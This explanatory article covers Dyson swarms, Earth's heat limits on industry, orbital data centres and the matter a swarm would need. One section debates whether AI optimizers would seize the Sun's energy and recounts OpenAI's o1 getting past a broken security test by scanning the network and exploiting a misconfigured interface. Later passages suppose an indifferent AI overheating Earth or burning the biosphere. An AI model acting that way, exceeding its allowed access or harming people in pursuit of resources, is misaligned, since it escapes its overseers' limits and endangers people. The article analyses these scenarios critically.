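# Dyson swarms and dismantled planets: when Earth's sunlight or matter would be taken

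## The Sun's output, Earth's share and the idea of a Dyson swarm

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical set of solar collectors orbiting a star that together catch much or all of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson first treated the idea scientifically in 1960, when he suggested that astronomers look for the heat of such structures around other stars. So far, humanity has put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), enough to block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light. The swarm comes up in discussions of the far future and of very powerful AI because it would supply close to the most energy that any industry could draw from the Sun, and because its builders might take Earth's sunlight or even its matter.

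Whether they would is not obvious, since Earth's share of the light is tiny. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, the figure that Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, use in their study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. That power leaves the Sun evenly in all directions. At Earth's distance d, about 1.496 × 10^11 metres, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with a radius R of about 6.371 × 10^6 metres, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share is the ratio of the two:

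πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives nearly the same number, 4.54 × 10^-10, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, or about 1.7 × 10^17 watts.

A builder could therefore take nearly all the Sun's light and leave Earth's share alone. But a swarm that completely surrounds the Sun inside Earth's orbit would block sunlight in every direction, including Earth's, unless the builder deliberately left a gap or steered the collectors clear of the line between the Sun and Earth.

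### Dyson's proposal of 1960

Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a report of about a page in *Science*, aimed to give astronomers something to look for besides radio signals. He reasoned that industry develops very fast compared with the life of a star, so any aliens within our view have probably had millions of years to expand. By then, he thought, population pressure would have pushed them to the limits of their matter and energy. He used our solar system only as a model for estimating those limits. Its largest planet, Jupiter, has a mass of 2 × 10^27 kilograms, and he put the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts.

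Dyson then gave reasons for thinking that use of resources on this scale is "not absurd". Population and industry growing at 1 percent a year would multiply by 10^12 in about 3,000 years. He estimated that disassembling and rearranging a planet of Jupiter's size would take about 10^37 joules (10^44 ergs in his units), as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years. He also calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a spherical shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to about 200 grams per square centimetre, or two tonnes per square metre. The shell would be two to three metres thick, which he thought was enough to live in and to hold the machinery for using the sunlight.

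Dyson's figure of 800 years is best read as a round order of magnitude. Binding energy is the least energy needed to pull all of a body's matter apart against its own gravity. For a uniform sphere with Jupiter's mass and radius, a textbook calculation (not Dyson's) gives about 2 × 10^36 joules, or some 170 years of solar output. Jupiter's dense centre would raise this somewhat. Dyson's figure also assumes that the builders can already use the Sun's whole output, when they would start with almost none of it. An appendix to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), a search of satellite data for such objects, treats this as a bootstrap problem and puts the likely construction time at much more than a thousand years.

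Whatever a swarm's occupants do with the Sun's light, nearly all of it ends as waste heat, which the structure must radiate away. Dyson expected the surface to be at 200 to 300 kelvin and to glow in the infrared at a wavelength of around 10 microns. The standard formula for a black body gives a temperature in that range, about 278 kelvin (5 degrees Celsius) at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. Dyson's original paper places the shell well outside Earth's orbit, so it would not have come between Earth and the Sun. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) instead places his shell at roughly Earth's distance, where the same mass would make a layer four times as heavy per square metre.

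About our own future Dyson was explicit: "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system."

### Why a swarm and not a solid shell

Dyson's 1960 paper used the terms "shell" and "artificial biosphere", and readers pictured a solid ball. Bradbury (2001), in the mailing-list post *Re: Dyson shell redux*, recalled that one science newsletter was calling it a "hollow ball" within a couple of weeks. In a 1960 reply to letters in *Science*, quoted by Wright (2020) in *Dyson Spheres*, Dyson said that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits. Wright keeps "Dyson sphere" as the name for any arrangement of artificial material round a star that gives off a lot of waste heat. The narrower term "Dyson swarm" fits what Dyson had in mind.

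The first problem with a solid shell is stability. The gravity of a uniform hollow sphere cancels out everywhere inside it, so the shell exerts no net pull on the star and, by Newton's third law, the star exerts none on the shell. Nothing therefore keeps the shell centred on the star, and a meteor strike would set it drifting until it hit the star. Wright finds that the pressure of sunlight would not help, because it exerts no net push on a closed shell of any shape that absorbs all the light. He concludes that a perfect sphere would need constant station-keeping, and that any other shape would make the problem worse.

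The other problem is that the shell would have to be far stronger than any known material, and it would also tend to buckle. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* reproduces a calculation by Frank Palmer that compares the stress in a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun with the stress at the base of a tower standing in Earth's gravity. The FAQ gives the tower's height as 80,000 to 90,000 kilometres, but the formula beside it gives about 45,000, which is still far more than any known material could support.

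The instability result has one recent exception. *Ringworlds And Dyson Spheres Can Be Stable* (Cowing, 2025) reports that a rigid ring or shell can be stable in a system with two large masses. The Sun has no companion star, so the finding is of little use to a builder in the solar system.

Separate collectors avoid these problems because each one orbits the Sun as a planet does. No large internal forces act on them, so they can be thin and made of ordinary material. Builders can also add them one at a time and use power from the early ones to make more. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) counts this feedback among the design's main advantages. Sandberg's FAQ also describes a variant made of statites, collectors so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up and they don't need to orbit.

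Among the problems with swarms, Armstrong and Sandberg list the risk of collisions, collectors that shade one another, and the difficulty of catching all the light at any given time. The appendix to the satellite search adds that a spherical swarm might collapse into a disc under its own gravity, though solar sails could perhaps steer the pieces. So the covering fraction, the share of the Sun's light that the swarm intercepts, would probably stay somewhat below one, and somebody or something would have to coordinate the collectors' movements for as long as the swarm lasted. According to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), solid structures would be extremely unstable, while operators can actively manage a swarm.

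### What calculations about unbuilt machines can show

All these figures are exploratory engineering, the engineer K. Eric Drexler's term for working out what known physics allows, whether or not anyone plans to build it. Drexler described its subject as the "timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. Its result, as defined on LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* page, is an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, whereas ordinary engineering ends in a product.

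Drexler uses rockets as an example in an extract published in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). He points out that early in the twentieth century, the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood, but the metalworking and engineering skill needed for large vehicles did not exist. Someone who knew the physics could have shown that a flight to the Moon was possible, but could not have used the same equations to work out when it would happen, what it would cost or which country would do it.

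A design that works on paper sets a lower bound on what future builders could do, since they may find something better. Conservation laws set an upper bound, as no swarm can collect more energy than the Sun emits and taking a planet apart requires at least its binding energy. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that this method has a weakness, because showing that a machine is compatible with physics is much easier than "estimating when, how and if" anyone could build it.

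Armstrong and Sandberg bridge the gap with two assumptions, that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that any task people can perform can be automated. A swarm depends mostly on the second. If machines can build more machines, scale stops being a barrier, and even a planet can be mined for material. Their plan starts with Mercury. Their precedent is a 1980 NASA design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon, but it is only a design, so the assumption remains plausible but untested.

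Dyson's short argument combines claims of very different strength. Physics and astronomy establish the Sun's output, Jupiter's mass and the order of magnitude of the energy needed to dismantle Jupiter. But Dyson also assumes that industry would grow steadily for three thousand years and that a species would want to use everything within reach. Calculations of mass or energy cannot support the second assumption, because it is about goals.

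### Why an AI might want the Sun

For AI, the assumption about goals is a claim about optimizers, agents that keep acquiring resources as long as they advance their goals at all, rather than stopping once things are good enough. If an optimizer's goal is open-ended, so that more is always at least slightly better, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. Such an AI could want a Dyson swarm without being hostile to humans. For example, an AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can use more power to run more computers, and one that wants to be ever more certain that a small object stays safe can build more layers of defence.

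Yudkowsky thinks real AI systems would be like this, and his post gives several reasons. The simplest is commercial. If an AI settled in the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. He also argues that training on harder and harder problems teaches persistence in general. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a computer-security test in which the target program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the target and read the answer from its logs.

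His more technical reasons concern goals. A lazy agent might find that the easiest course is to build a successor that isn't lazy, so its willingness to stop may not last. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred untidy goals, one more unit of energy will probably always further at least one of them a little, which by his account is enough to make the AI want all of the Sun's energy.

Others reject the conclusion. Some expect advanced AIs to use a modest amount of power and then stop, and the post responds to people who think the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. Whether AIs would spare Earth because they would give up little by sparing it is a separate dispute. The evidence for the optimizer claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's confidence suggests. In the o1 episode, the model persisted towards a goal with a definite end, obtaining a short piece of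 text, which isn't evidence that it would seek resources beyond that goal. Companies have reason to want AI that works tirelessly on hard problems, but an AI that works tirelessly on cancer can still stop once it finds a cure. The point about lazy agents shows that an AI that stops might not keep stopping, but it doesn't show that the AI would take everything. Much depends on what kind of goals training produces, which nobody can yet predict.

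### Dismantling, shade and heat

An AI or a civilisation that wanted energy and matter on this scale could harm Earth in three ways, which need not happen together.

The most drastic option is to remove Earth's matter. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson described a physically possible method of using electromagnetic forces to spin a planet faster and faster until its equator flies off and it becomes a disc. "I wasn't advocating that," he added. Builders would have reason to do this to Earth only if they wanted its material in particular or had run short elsewhere.

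A Dyson swarm made entirely from Mercury or the asteroids could darken Earth's sky without using any of Earth's matter, if it lay inside Earth's orbit and its builders left no gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

Industry could overheat Earth without a Dyson swarm. Nearly all the energy used by industry on Earth's surface becomes waste heat. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it to space, and it must get warmer to radiate faster. Sandberg's FAQ notes that if energy use keeps growing exponentially, it will one day exceed all the energy Earth receives from the Sun. Cheap fusion power would not help, because its waste heat would also have to be radiated to space.

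## How far industry could grow on Earth before heat stops it

An industry run by machines would grow first on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are. Moving it off Earth is slow for now. SpaceX says only about 3,000 tons of payload reached orbit in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal*. If the industry kept doubling on the ground, its waste heat could make Earth dangerous for people long before a swarm existed. Waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts, or less than five trillionths of the Sun's output, would be enough to cause noticeable warming.

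### The planet's heat balance

Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest. It absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface, day and night, and its temperature holds steady when it radiates the same amount to space. Waste heat from fusion, fission and fossil fuels adds to the heat Earth has to radiate, so the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

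The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power F that an ideal surface radiates per square metre at absolute temperature T:

F = σT⁴, where σ = 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin⁴

Seen from space, Earth radiates like an ideal surface at about 255 kelvin. This is colder than the ground because most of the radiation escapes from high in the atmosphere. Near that temperature, Earth emits about 3.8 more watts per square metre for each kelvin it warms. One percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts is 1.7 × 10^15 watts, or 3.4 watts per square metre of its surface, so the planet would have to warm by about 0.9 kelvin to radiate away that much extra heat.

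Climate feedbacks would roughly triple this warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms Earth by about 3 kelvin. If waste heat acts the same way, 3.4 watts per square metre would eventually warm Earth by nearly 3 kelvin. The oceans would delay the warming, since heating all their water by one kelvin takes about a century at 1.7 × 10^15 watts.

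Humanity is still far below this level. The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, the reference figure in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025). That is an average of 2 × 10^13 watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Energy use would have to grow 85-fold to reach 1 percent of intercepted sunlight. That would take 150 years at 3 percent growth a year, or about six and a half years if energy use doubled every year. No large economy has come near that doubling rate, but self-replicating factories might reach it.

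### Balbi and Lingam's model

Balbi and Lingam, who study the conditions for life on other planets, asked how long any planet could stay habitable while its inhabitants used ever more energy. Their model is one equation for the whole planet:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the sunlight arriving per square metre (1,360 watts for Earth), A is the share reflected, Q is the waste heat per square metre and T is the surface temperature. The factor τ stands for how easily heat gets out through the atmosphere. If T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, the warming is:

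ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / (1 − A)S)^(1/4) − 1]

For 3.4 watts per square metre, the formula gives 1.0 kelvin of warming, close to the estimate above. Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against earlier climate simulations of the continental United States and western Europe that assumed 1.2 watts of waste heat per square metre. The formula gave 0.36 kelvin of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54, so the formula's estimates are somewhat low.

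They treat two levels of warming as dangerous. Warming of 6 kelvin, if it came quickly, might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. Warming of 42 kelvin would raise the average surface temperature to about 330 kelvin, at which large amounts of water vapour reach the upper atmosphere and the planet gradually loses its water to space. If energy use grows 1 percent a year from its level in 1800, they find that dangerous heating arrives within roughly 1,000 years. Their formula puts the first level about 970 years after 1800 and the second about 1,180 years after. Starting from energy use in 2022, warming would reach the two levels in about 630 and 840 years at 1 percent growth, or 210 and 280 years at 3 percent.

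The growth rate matters far more than efficiency in this model. Cutting waste heat tenfold would delay the heat limit by 230 years at 1 percent annual growth, but by only about three years and four months if industry doubled every year.

Balbi and Lingam also report, less convincingly, that a civilisation confined to an Earth-like planet would lose habitable conditions at level 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which rates civilisations by the power they use. In their version of the scale, level 1 is 10^16 watts and each further tenth of a level is a tenfold increase. Their reported limit is therefore at most 10^15 watts, which by their own equation would warm Earth by less than 1 kelvin. Their formula for the limit gives a level of about 1.17 instead, using the usual estimates of how much sunlight a planet can receive and still keep liquid water.

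Later work mostly disputes the assumption of steady growth. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) rejects the 1 percent rate on statistical grounds and cites a study by Haqq-Misra and colleagues of Earth's technology a thousand years from now, in which growth continues in only four of ten scenarios. The objection is fair for a forecast about people but weaker for a machine economy, whose growth would depend on how fast machines can copy themselves and what goals they are built to pursue.

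### When the oceans would start to go

Balbi and Lingam keep τ fixed, but a wet planet gets worse at shedding heat as it warms. Water vapour absorbs infrared strongly. Once the air holds enough of it, radiation from the ground no longer reaches space, and only a high layer of the moist atmosphere can radiate to space. The temperature of that layer depends on the properties of water and hardly at all on the temperature of the surface. As the surface warms, the heat the planet radiates therefore levels off at about 280 to 290 watts per square metre.

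Earth already absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun, so it can take only 40 to 50 more. Over the whole surface that is 2.0 to 2.6 × 10^16 watts, or 12 to 15 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Above that load, the surface keeps heating and water keeps evaporating, and the planet can't reach a thermal balance until the oceans are gone. With τ fixed, Balbi and Lingam's equation gives their figure of 330 kelvin at about 170 watts per square metre of added heat, so it overstates the safe load by around a factor of four.

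The threshold is uncertain. Dry air over the subtropics lets out more heat than saturated air would, which would raise the threshold. Thicker clouds could also raise it by reflecting more sunlight, or lower it by trapping heat.

Large parts of Earth could become uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals well before then. Balbi and Lingam cite earlier work on heat stress which found that 12 kelvin of warming could be enough. If climate feedbacks stay as strong as they are today, that much warming takes about 15 watts per square metre of added heat, or less than 5 percent of intercepted sunlight. The oceans would last much longer. Evaporating them takes about 3.5 × 10^27 joules, so an industry that exceeded the limit by 10^16 watts would need around 11,000 years to do it.

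Papers disagree on whether industry could avoid the heat problem by using solar power. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) calls computing on solar or wind power thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that was already flowing, while *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) holds that all energy use warms the planet, whatever the source. Balbi and Lingam fall between the two, counting as new heat only the light that a dark panel absorbs but the ground would have reflected. For perfectly black panels on a planet that reflects 30 percent of sunlight, this is 30 percent of the power they collect. That figure is probably too high for Earth, where clouds do much of the reflecting and panels on the ground can't darken them. But solar power on the ground can't exceed the 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that Earth intercepts, and power beamed down from collectors in space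 would add its full amount as heat.

Balbi and Lingam mention another way to raise the heat limit: shading the planet with reflective particles in the air or screens in space. Blocking all sunlight would allow 280 to 290 watts of waste heat per square metre, about six times the limit without shading. Intelligent machines might accept this, but it would kill nearly everything that depends on photosynthesis.

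### Machines that can work at 400 kelvin

An AI indifferent to living things would have no reason to stop expanding industry when the oceans began to evaporate. Its limit would be the highest temperature at which its equipment works. Manufacturers already rate some electronics for use at 125 degrees Celsius (398 kelvin), so 400 kelvin is a reasonable round figure for that limit.

An ideal surface at 400 kelvin radiates about 1,450 watts per square metre, or 7.4 × 10^17 watts over the whole Earth. Subtracting the sunlight that Earth absorbs leaves about 6 × 10^17 watts for industry. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets a similar boundary, which it calls the "Kelvin Limit", at 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. At that temperature, the same calculation leaves 4.4 × 10^17 watts for industry.

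Both figures assume the surface radiates straight to space, which a planet covered in steam can't do. The machines would first have to remove the water or lift their radiators above the atmosphere. Boiling the oceans with 6 × 10^17 watts would take about two centuries, so an industry that doubled every year would reach this power level long before the planet had dried out.

Heat would limit industry before fuel did. If machines could fuse all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans, the energy would last for more than 800,000 years at this rate. Running the machines hotter would not raise the heat limit much. To release even a millionth of the Sun's output, Earth's surface would have to glow at 1,900 kelvin, which is above the melting point of iron.

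Starting from today's 2 × 10^13 watts, each level is this far off:

| Level of power use | Watts | Multiple of today's use | Years at 3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10^15 | 85 | 150 | 6.4 |
| Oceans begin to be lost | 2.0–2.6 × 10^16 | 1,000–1,300 | 230–240 | 10 |
| Dry surface at 400 kelvin | 6 × 10^17 | 30,000 | 350 | 15 |
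| Whole solar output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^13 | 1,030 | 44 |

Even if Earth were allowed to get as hot as is practical, industry on it could therefore use less than two billionths of the Sun's power. At most 15 of the 44 doublings between today's economy and a complete swarm could happen on Earth.

If a small self-copying factory could start an industry on the Moon or Mercury, an optimizer might move most of its growth there well before it neared Earth's heat limit. But starting an industry in space would give it no reason to shut down the one on Earth. The danger to people depends on how much it builds on Earth in the meantime, and its industry there would cross the harmful levels within about nine doublings.

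### Burning the biosphere

Some people who worry about AI have suggested that an indifferent AI would burn plants and animals for energy early on. A faster start could matter a great deal to an AI that wanted to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range. They estimate from memory that a square metre of biosphere holds roughly ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

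For land, the estimate is about right. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning them would release about 2.2 × 10^22 joules. That is roughly 150 megajoules per square metre of land, or about nine days of sunlight at the ground, which averages about 16 megajoules per square metre a day.

The biosphere is a small store of energy for a large industry, though. It holds about as much energy as humans now use in 35 years, but Earth intercepts that much sunlight in 35 hours, and the Sun emits that much energy in some 60 millionths of a second. Burning the biosphere in power stations that turn 35 percent of the heat into electricity would yield about 52 megajoules per square metre of land, and only once. A solar panel with 20 percent efficiency on the same land would produce more than that in 16 days and keep producing for decades. Proven reserves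 of coal, oil and gas hold about twice as much energy as the biosphere, and existing power stations can burn them.

Industry's demand for land and its waste heat threaten living things much more than their value as fuel does. An AI could build solar panels and also burn the forest, and an optimizer might do so if burning the wood yields more energy than harvesting it uses. But the extra fuel would make a real difference only for a short time, and clearing the forest to make room for panels would destroy it whether or not the wood was burned.

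### Data centres in orbit

To grow past Earth's heat limit, industry would have to put its machines and their radiators in space. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes this for AI data centres. Companies now plan to build data centres in space, though more because of the electricity shortage on the ground than because of the heat limit.

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. They would orbit 500 to 2,000 kilometres up, and the application calls the system a "first step" towards Kardashev's level II, the use of a star's full power, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC conditionally approved the application on 25 November. SpaceX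 must have its first satellite working by November 2033 and all one million by November 2040, and it needs further approval of its debris plans before using orbits above 600 kilometres, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports. Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the application, and L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions and failed satellite disposal among the concerns.

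SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists the first model as 20 metres high and 70 metres across, with an average computing load of 120 kilowatts. One satellite could therefore block sunlight over an area of at most 1,400 square metres, and a million could block at most 1,400 square kilometres. Even if all of them were directly between Earth and the Sun and faced the Sun, they would block about 0.001 percent of Earth's sunlight. The Sun's brightness varies by about ninety times that amount over its 11-year cycle. The real figure would be lower, because satellites in orbits that follow the line between day and night mostly catch light that would have missed Earth.

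Together the million satellites would run 120 gigawatts of computing, about 0.6 percent of present human energy use and 3 × 10^-16 of solar output. Each satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiators and up to 250 kilowatts of solar power, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, if both faces radiate freely, the radiators must run at about 313 kelvin to shed 120 kilowatts and 376 kelvin to shed 250.

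Google's plan, Project Suncatcher, is at an earlier stage. *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) describes an example cluster of 81 satellites carrying Google's AI chips at an altitude of 650 kilometres, all within a kilometre of a central one. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan* reports that a test craft with four chips and 1,000 watts of solar power was launched in October 2026. A cluster of 81 satellites as large as SpaceX's would block less than a billionth of Earth's sunlight.

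Elon Musk expects launches to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year and sees a path to a terawatt a year, according to Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers*. With satellites like the first model, each terawatt would add at most 12,000 square kilometres of shade. At a terawatt a year, blocking 1 percent of Earth's sunlight would take over a century, even if no satellite wore out and all of them stayed in front of the Sun. Launch capacity is far from supporting even the first million satellites, which would weigh about two million tons at SpaceX's stated 70 kilowatts per ton. Launching them at the 2025 rate would take roughly 600 to 700 years.

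## How much matter a swarm needs, and which bodies could supply it

Anything launched from Earth has to escape the strongest gravity of any rocky planet, so proposals for large swarms usually take their matter from somewhere else. How much they need depends on the total area of the collectors and on how much each square metre weighs:

M = 4πd² × f × m

Here M is the mass of the swarm, d its distance from the Sun, f the covering fraction and m the mass per area. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 5.79 × 10^10 metres, about 0.39 of Earth's. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a sphere of that radius has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Each gram per square metre over the whole sphere therefore adds 4.2 × 10^19 kilograms to the swarm.

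The matter a swarm needs grows with the square of its distance from the Sun, because the area to cover does. Surrounding the Sun with the same collectors at Earth's distance, one astronomical unit (AU), would take 6.7 times as much matter as at Mercury's. In the middle of the asteroid belt, at about 2.7 AU, it would take 49 times as much.

The formula also assumes that no collector shades another. If the collectors were placed at random, a total collector area equal to the sphere's would catch only 63 percent of the light, and catching 95 percent would take three times that area.

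### Three designs at Mercury's distance

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate the matter available for a swarm by supposing that half of Mercury's mass becomes reflecting surface. Spread over a sphere around the Sun, this gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, which they call ample. They think the most likely structure is a much lighter film, about 0.001 millimetres thick, on a network of stiffer struts. An iron film that thin weighs about 7.9 grams per square metre, so without its struts it would use about one five-hundredth of the available matter.

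A foil of 50 grams per square metre, slightly heavier than kitchen foil, lies between the two. The lightest option is a statite, which needs no orbit because sunlight holds it up. With full coverage at Mercury's distance, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Mass per area | Swarm mass (kg) | Share of Mercury | Share of the asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Mercury as reflectors | 3.92 kg/m² | 1.65 × 10^23 | 50% | 69 times the belt |
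| Foil | 50 g/m² | 2.1 × 10^21 | 0.6% | 88% |
| Iron film without struts | 7.9 g/m² | 3.3 × 10^20 | 0.1% | 14% |
| Reflecting statite | 1.53 g/m² | 6.4 × 10^19 | 0.02% | 2.7% |
| Absorbing statite | 0.77 g/m² | 3.2 × 10^19 | 0.01% | 1.3% |

The asteroid belt has a total mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, 3 percent of the Moon's. Spread over a whole sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would come to 57 grams per square metre. That is just about enough for a complete foil swarm, and a swarm of absorbing statites would use about 1 percent of the belt's mass.

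These low figures are relevant to an objection from 1985. According to the appendix of *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres*, Papagiannis argued that a system of separate space structures would block only 1 percent of a star's light but, in its view, he seems to have ignored swarms made mainly of thin silicon chips, solar panels or carbon nanotubes.

### The statite limit

Light carries momentum, so it pushes on whatever it hits. At distance d from the Sun, each square metre facing it receives a power of L / 4πd², where L is the solar output. Dividing by the speed of light c gives the push on a sheet that absorbs all of this light. The Sun's gravity pulls on the same square metre with a force of GSm / d², where G is the gravitational constant and S is the Sun's mass. The sheet hovers when the two forces are equal:

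L / 4πd²c = GSm / d²

m = L / 4πGSc ≈ 0.77 grams per square metre

Light pressure and gravity weaken at the same rate with distance, so a sheet with the right mass per unit area can hover at any distance from the Sun. A complete swarm of such sheets still needs more matter the farther out it is.

Sunlight pushes a perfect mirror twice as hard as an absorbing sheet, because the mirror reverses the light's momentum instead of just stopping it. The formula for a reflector in McInnes (2026), *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, works out to a limit of 1.53 grams per square metre for the Sun. The limit for an absorbing sheet is 0.78 grams, which an archived Wikipedia article, *Dyson sphere*, mistakenly gives for a fully reflective one. The article puts the lightest carbon-fibre sail material at 3 grams per square metre without payload, about twice the limit for a mirror and four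 times the limit for an absorber.

A working statite has an even tighter mass limit. The 0.77-gram figure assumes that the sheet radiates its waste heat equally from both faces. Heat radiated from the far side pushes the sheet back towards the Sun, so a lone sheet that radiated only from that side could have just a third of that mass. A mirror gets a stronger push from sunlight, but something else has to turn the light it reflects into power.

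Statites also have difficulty staying in place. If one drifts outwards, light pressure and gravity weaken by the same factor, so nothing brings it back. McInnes finds that static swarms of this kind are unstable, although a swarm that forms a dense cloud around the star could in principle stabilise itself. Heavier collectors avoid the problem by orbiting. Light pressure on an absorbing sheet of 57 grams per square metre cancels only about 1.3 percent of the Sun's gravity.

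### What sets the real minimum

Stiffening a collector adds little mass, because the struts need only keep the film flat against the pressure of sunlight and while the collector turns. Even at Mercury's distance, that pressure on an absorbing sheet is only 3 × 10^-5 newtons per square metre, roughly the weight of 3 milligrams on Earth. According to Wright, Dyson showed in 1966 that rigid structures up to a million kilometres across could exist in space and be very light.

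The equipment on a collector can weigh far more than its reflecting surface. Jack Smith's *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* describes satellites with a folding mirror 20 metres across. The paper gives the mirror's average thickness as 5 centimetres, but the mass it lists for the mirror, 89 kilograms, fits a thickness of 0.05 millimetres. The body of the satellite, with its electronics and steering, adds about 200 kilograms, bringing the total to 0.92 kilograms per square metre of mirror opening. A complete swarm of these satellites at Mercury's distance would take 12 percent of Mercury's mass, not counting the engines or solar cells that turn the reflected light into electricity.

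Power per kilogram is a useful test because it doesn't depend on where the swarm is. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the intercepted sunlight becomes useful power, which for a complete swarm is 1.3 × 10^26 watts. If builders used all of Mercury, the mirrors, engines and radiators together would have to deliver about 380 watts per kilogram. If they used only the asteroid belt, the equipment would have to deliver about 53,000 watts per kilogram.

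Solar arrays on present spacecraft deliver roughly 100 watts per kilogram at Earth's distance from the Sun, and the stronger sunlight near Mercury would multiply that several times if the cells could withstand the heat. A swarm made from Mercury could therefore use familiar kinds of equipment. A swarm made from the asteroids alone, catching all the Sun's light and converting a third of it to electricity, would need equipment that produces hundreds of times more power per kilogram than today's.

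The need to shed heat also adds mass. In a complete swarm, the inner sides of the collectors face other collectors, so heat can escape only outwards. At Mercury's distance, a black swarm would settle at about 633 kelvin (360 degrees Celsius), a temperature at which silicon solar cells produce very little power.

Armstrong and Sandberg instead propose lightweight mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines, perhaps combined with solar cells. The engines would waste two-thirds of the light's energy as heat and need radiators to shed it. A radiator at 900 kelvin emits 37 kilowatts per square metre, so each square metre of mirror would need about 0.16 square metres of radiating surface. Hotter radiators could be smaller but would make the engines less efficient.

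A swarm closer to the Sun needs less material but gets hotter. *On the possibility of the Dyson spheres observable beyond the infrared spectrum* (2018) considers smaller, hotter spheres for this reason, as long as they stay below their melting point. At 1,500 kelvin, a temperature at which iron is still solid, a black swarm would lie at about 0.07 AU and need only a thirtieth of the area it would need at Mercury's distance.

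A sphere built farther from its star is more efficient but needs much more matter. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, halving the energy a sphere wastes takes 16 times the mass, so builders would probably settle for fairly warm spheres with efficiencies in the tens of percent.

Only some of a planet's matter is useful for building collectors, so Armstrong and Sandberg count only half of Mercury as suitable. The gas giants contain much less usable matter than their size suggests. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, points out that most of their mass is hydrogen and helium, while structures would probably need heavier elements.

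Silicon is the natural choice for solar cells. According to *Natural and Artificial Spectral Edges in Exoplanets* (2017), the main reason to expect it in very large arrays is its high cosmic abundance compared with other solar-cell materials.

Collectors also have to survive radiation and dust, and protection can weigh more than the part it protects. In 1985 Space Research Associates designed solar power satellites for the Space Studies Institute (SSI) that would be made from lunar rock. In their report, *SPS Built of Lunar Material*, the silicon cells are 50 microns (0.05 millimetres) thick, with a 75-micron silica cover and a 50-micron silica backing. At ordinary densities for silicon and silica, the cell weighs about 120 grams per square metre and the cover 165. Together the three layers weigh roughly 390 grams per square metre, a tenth of Armstrong and Sandberg's budget but seven times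 what the asteroid belt could supply.

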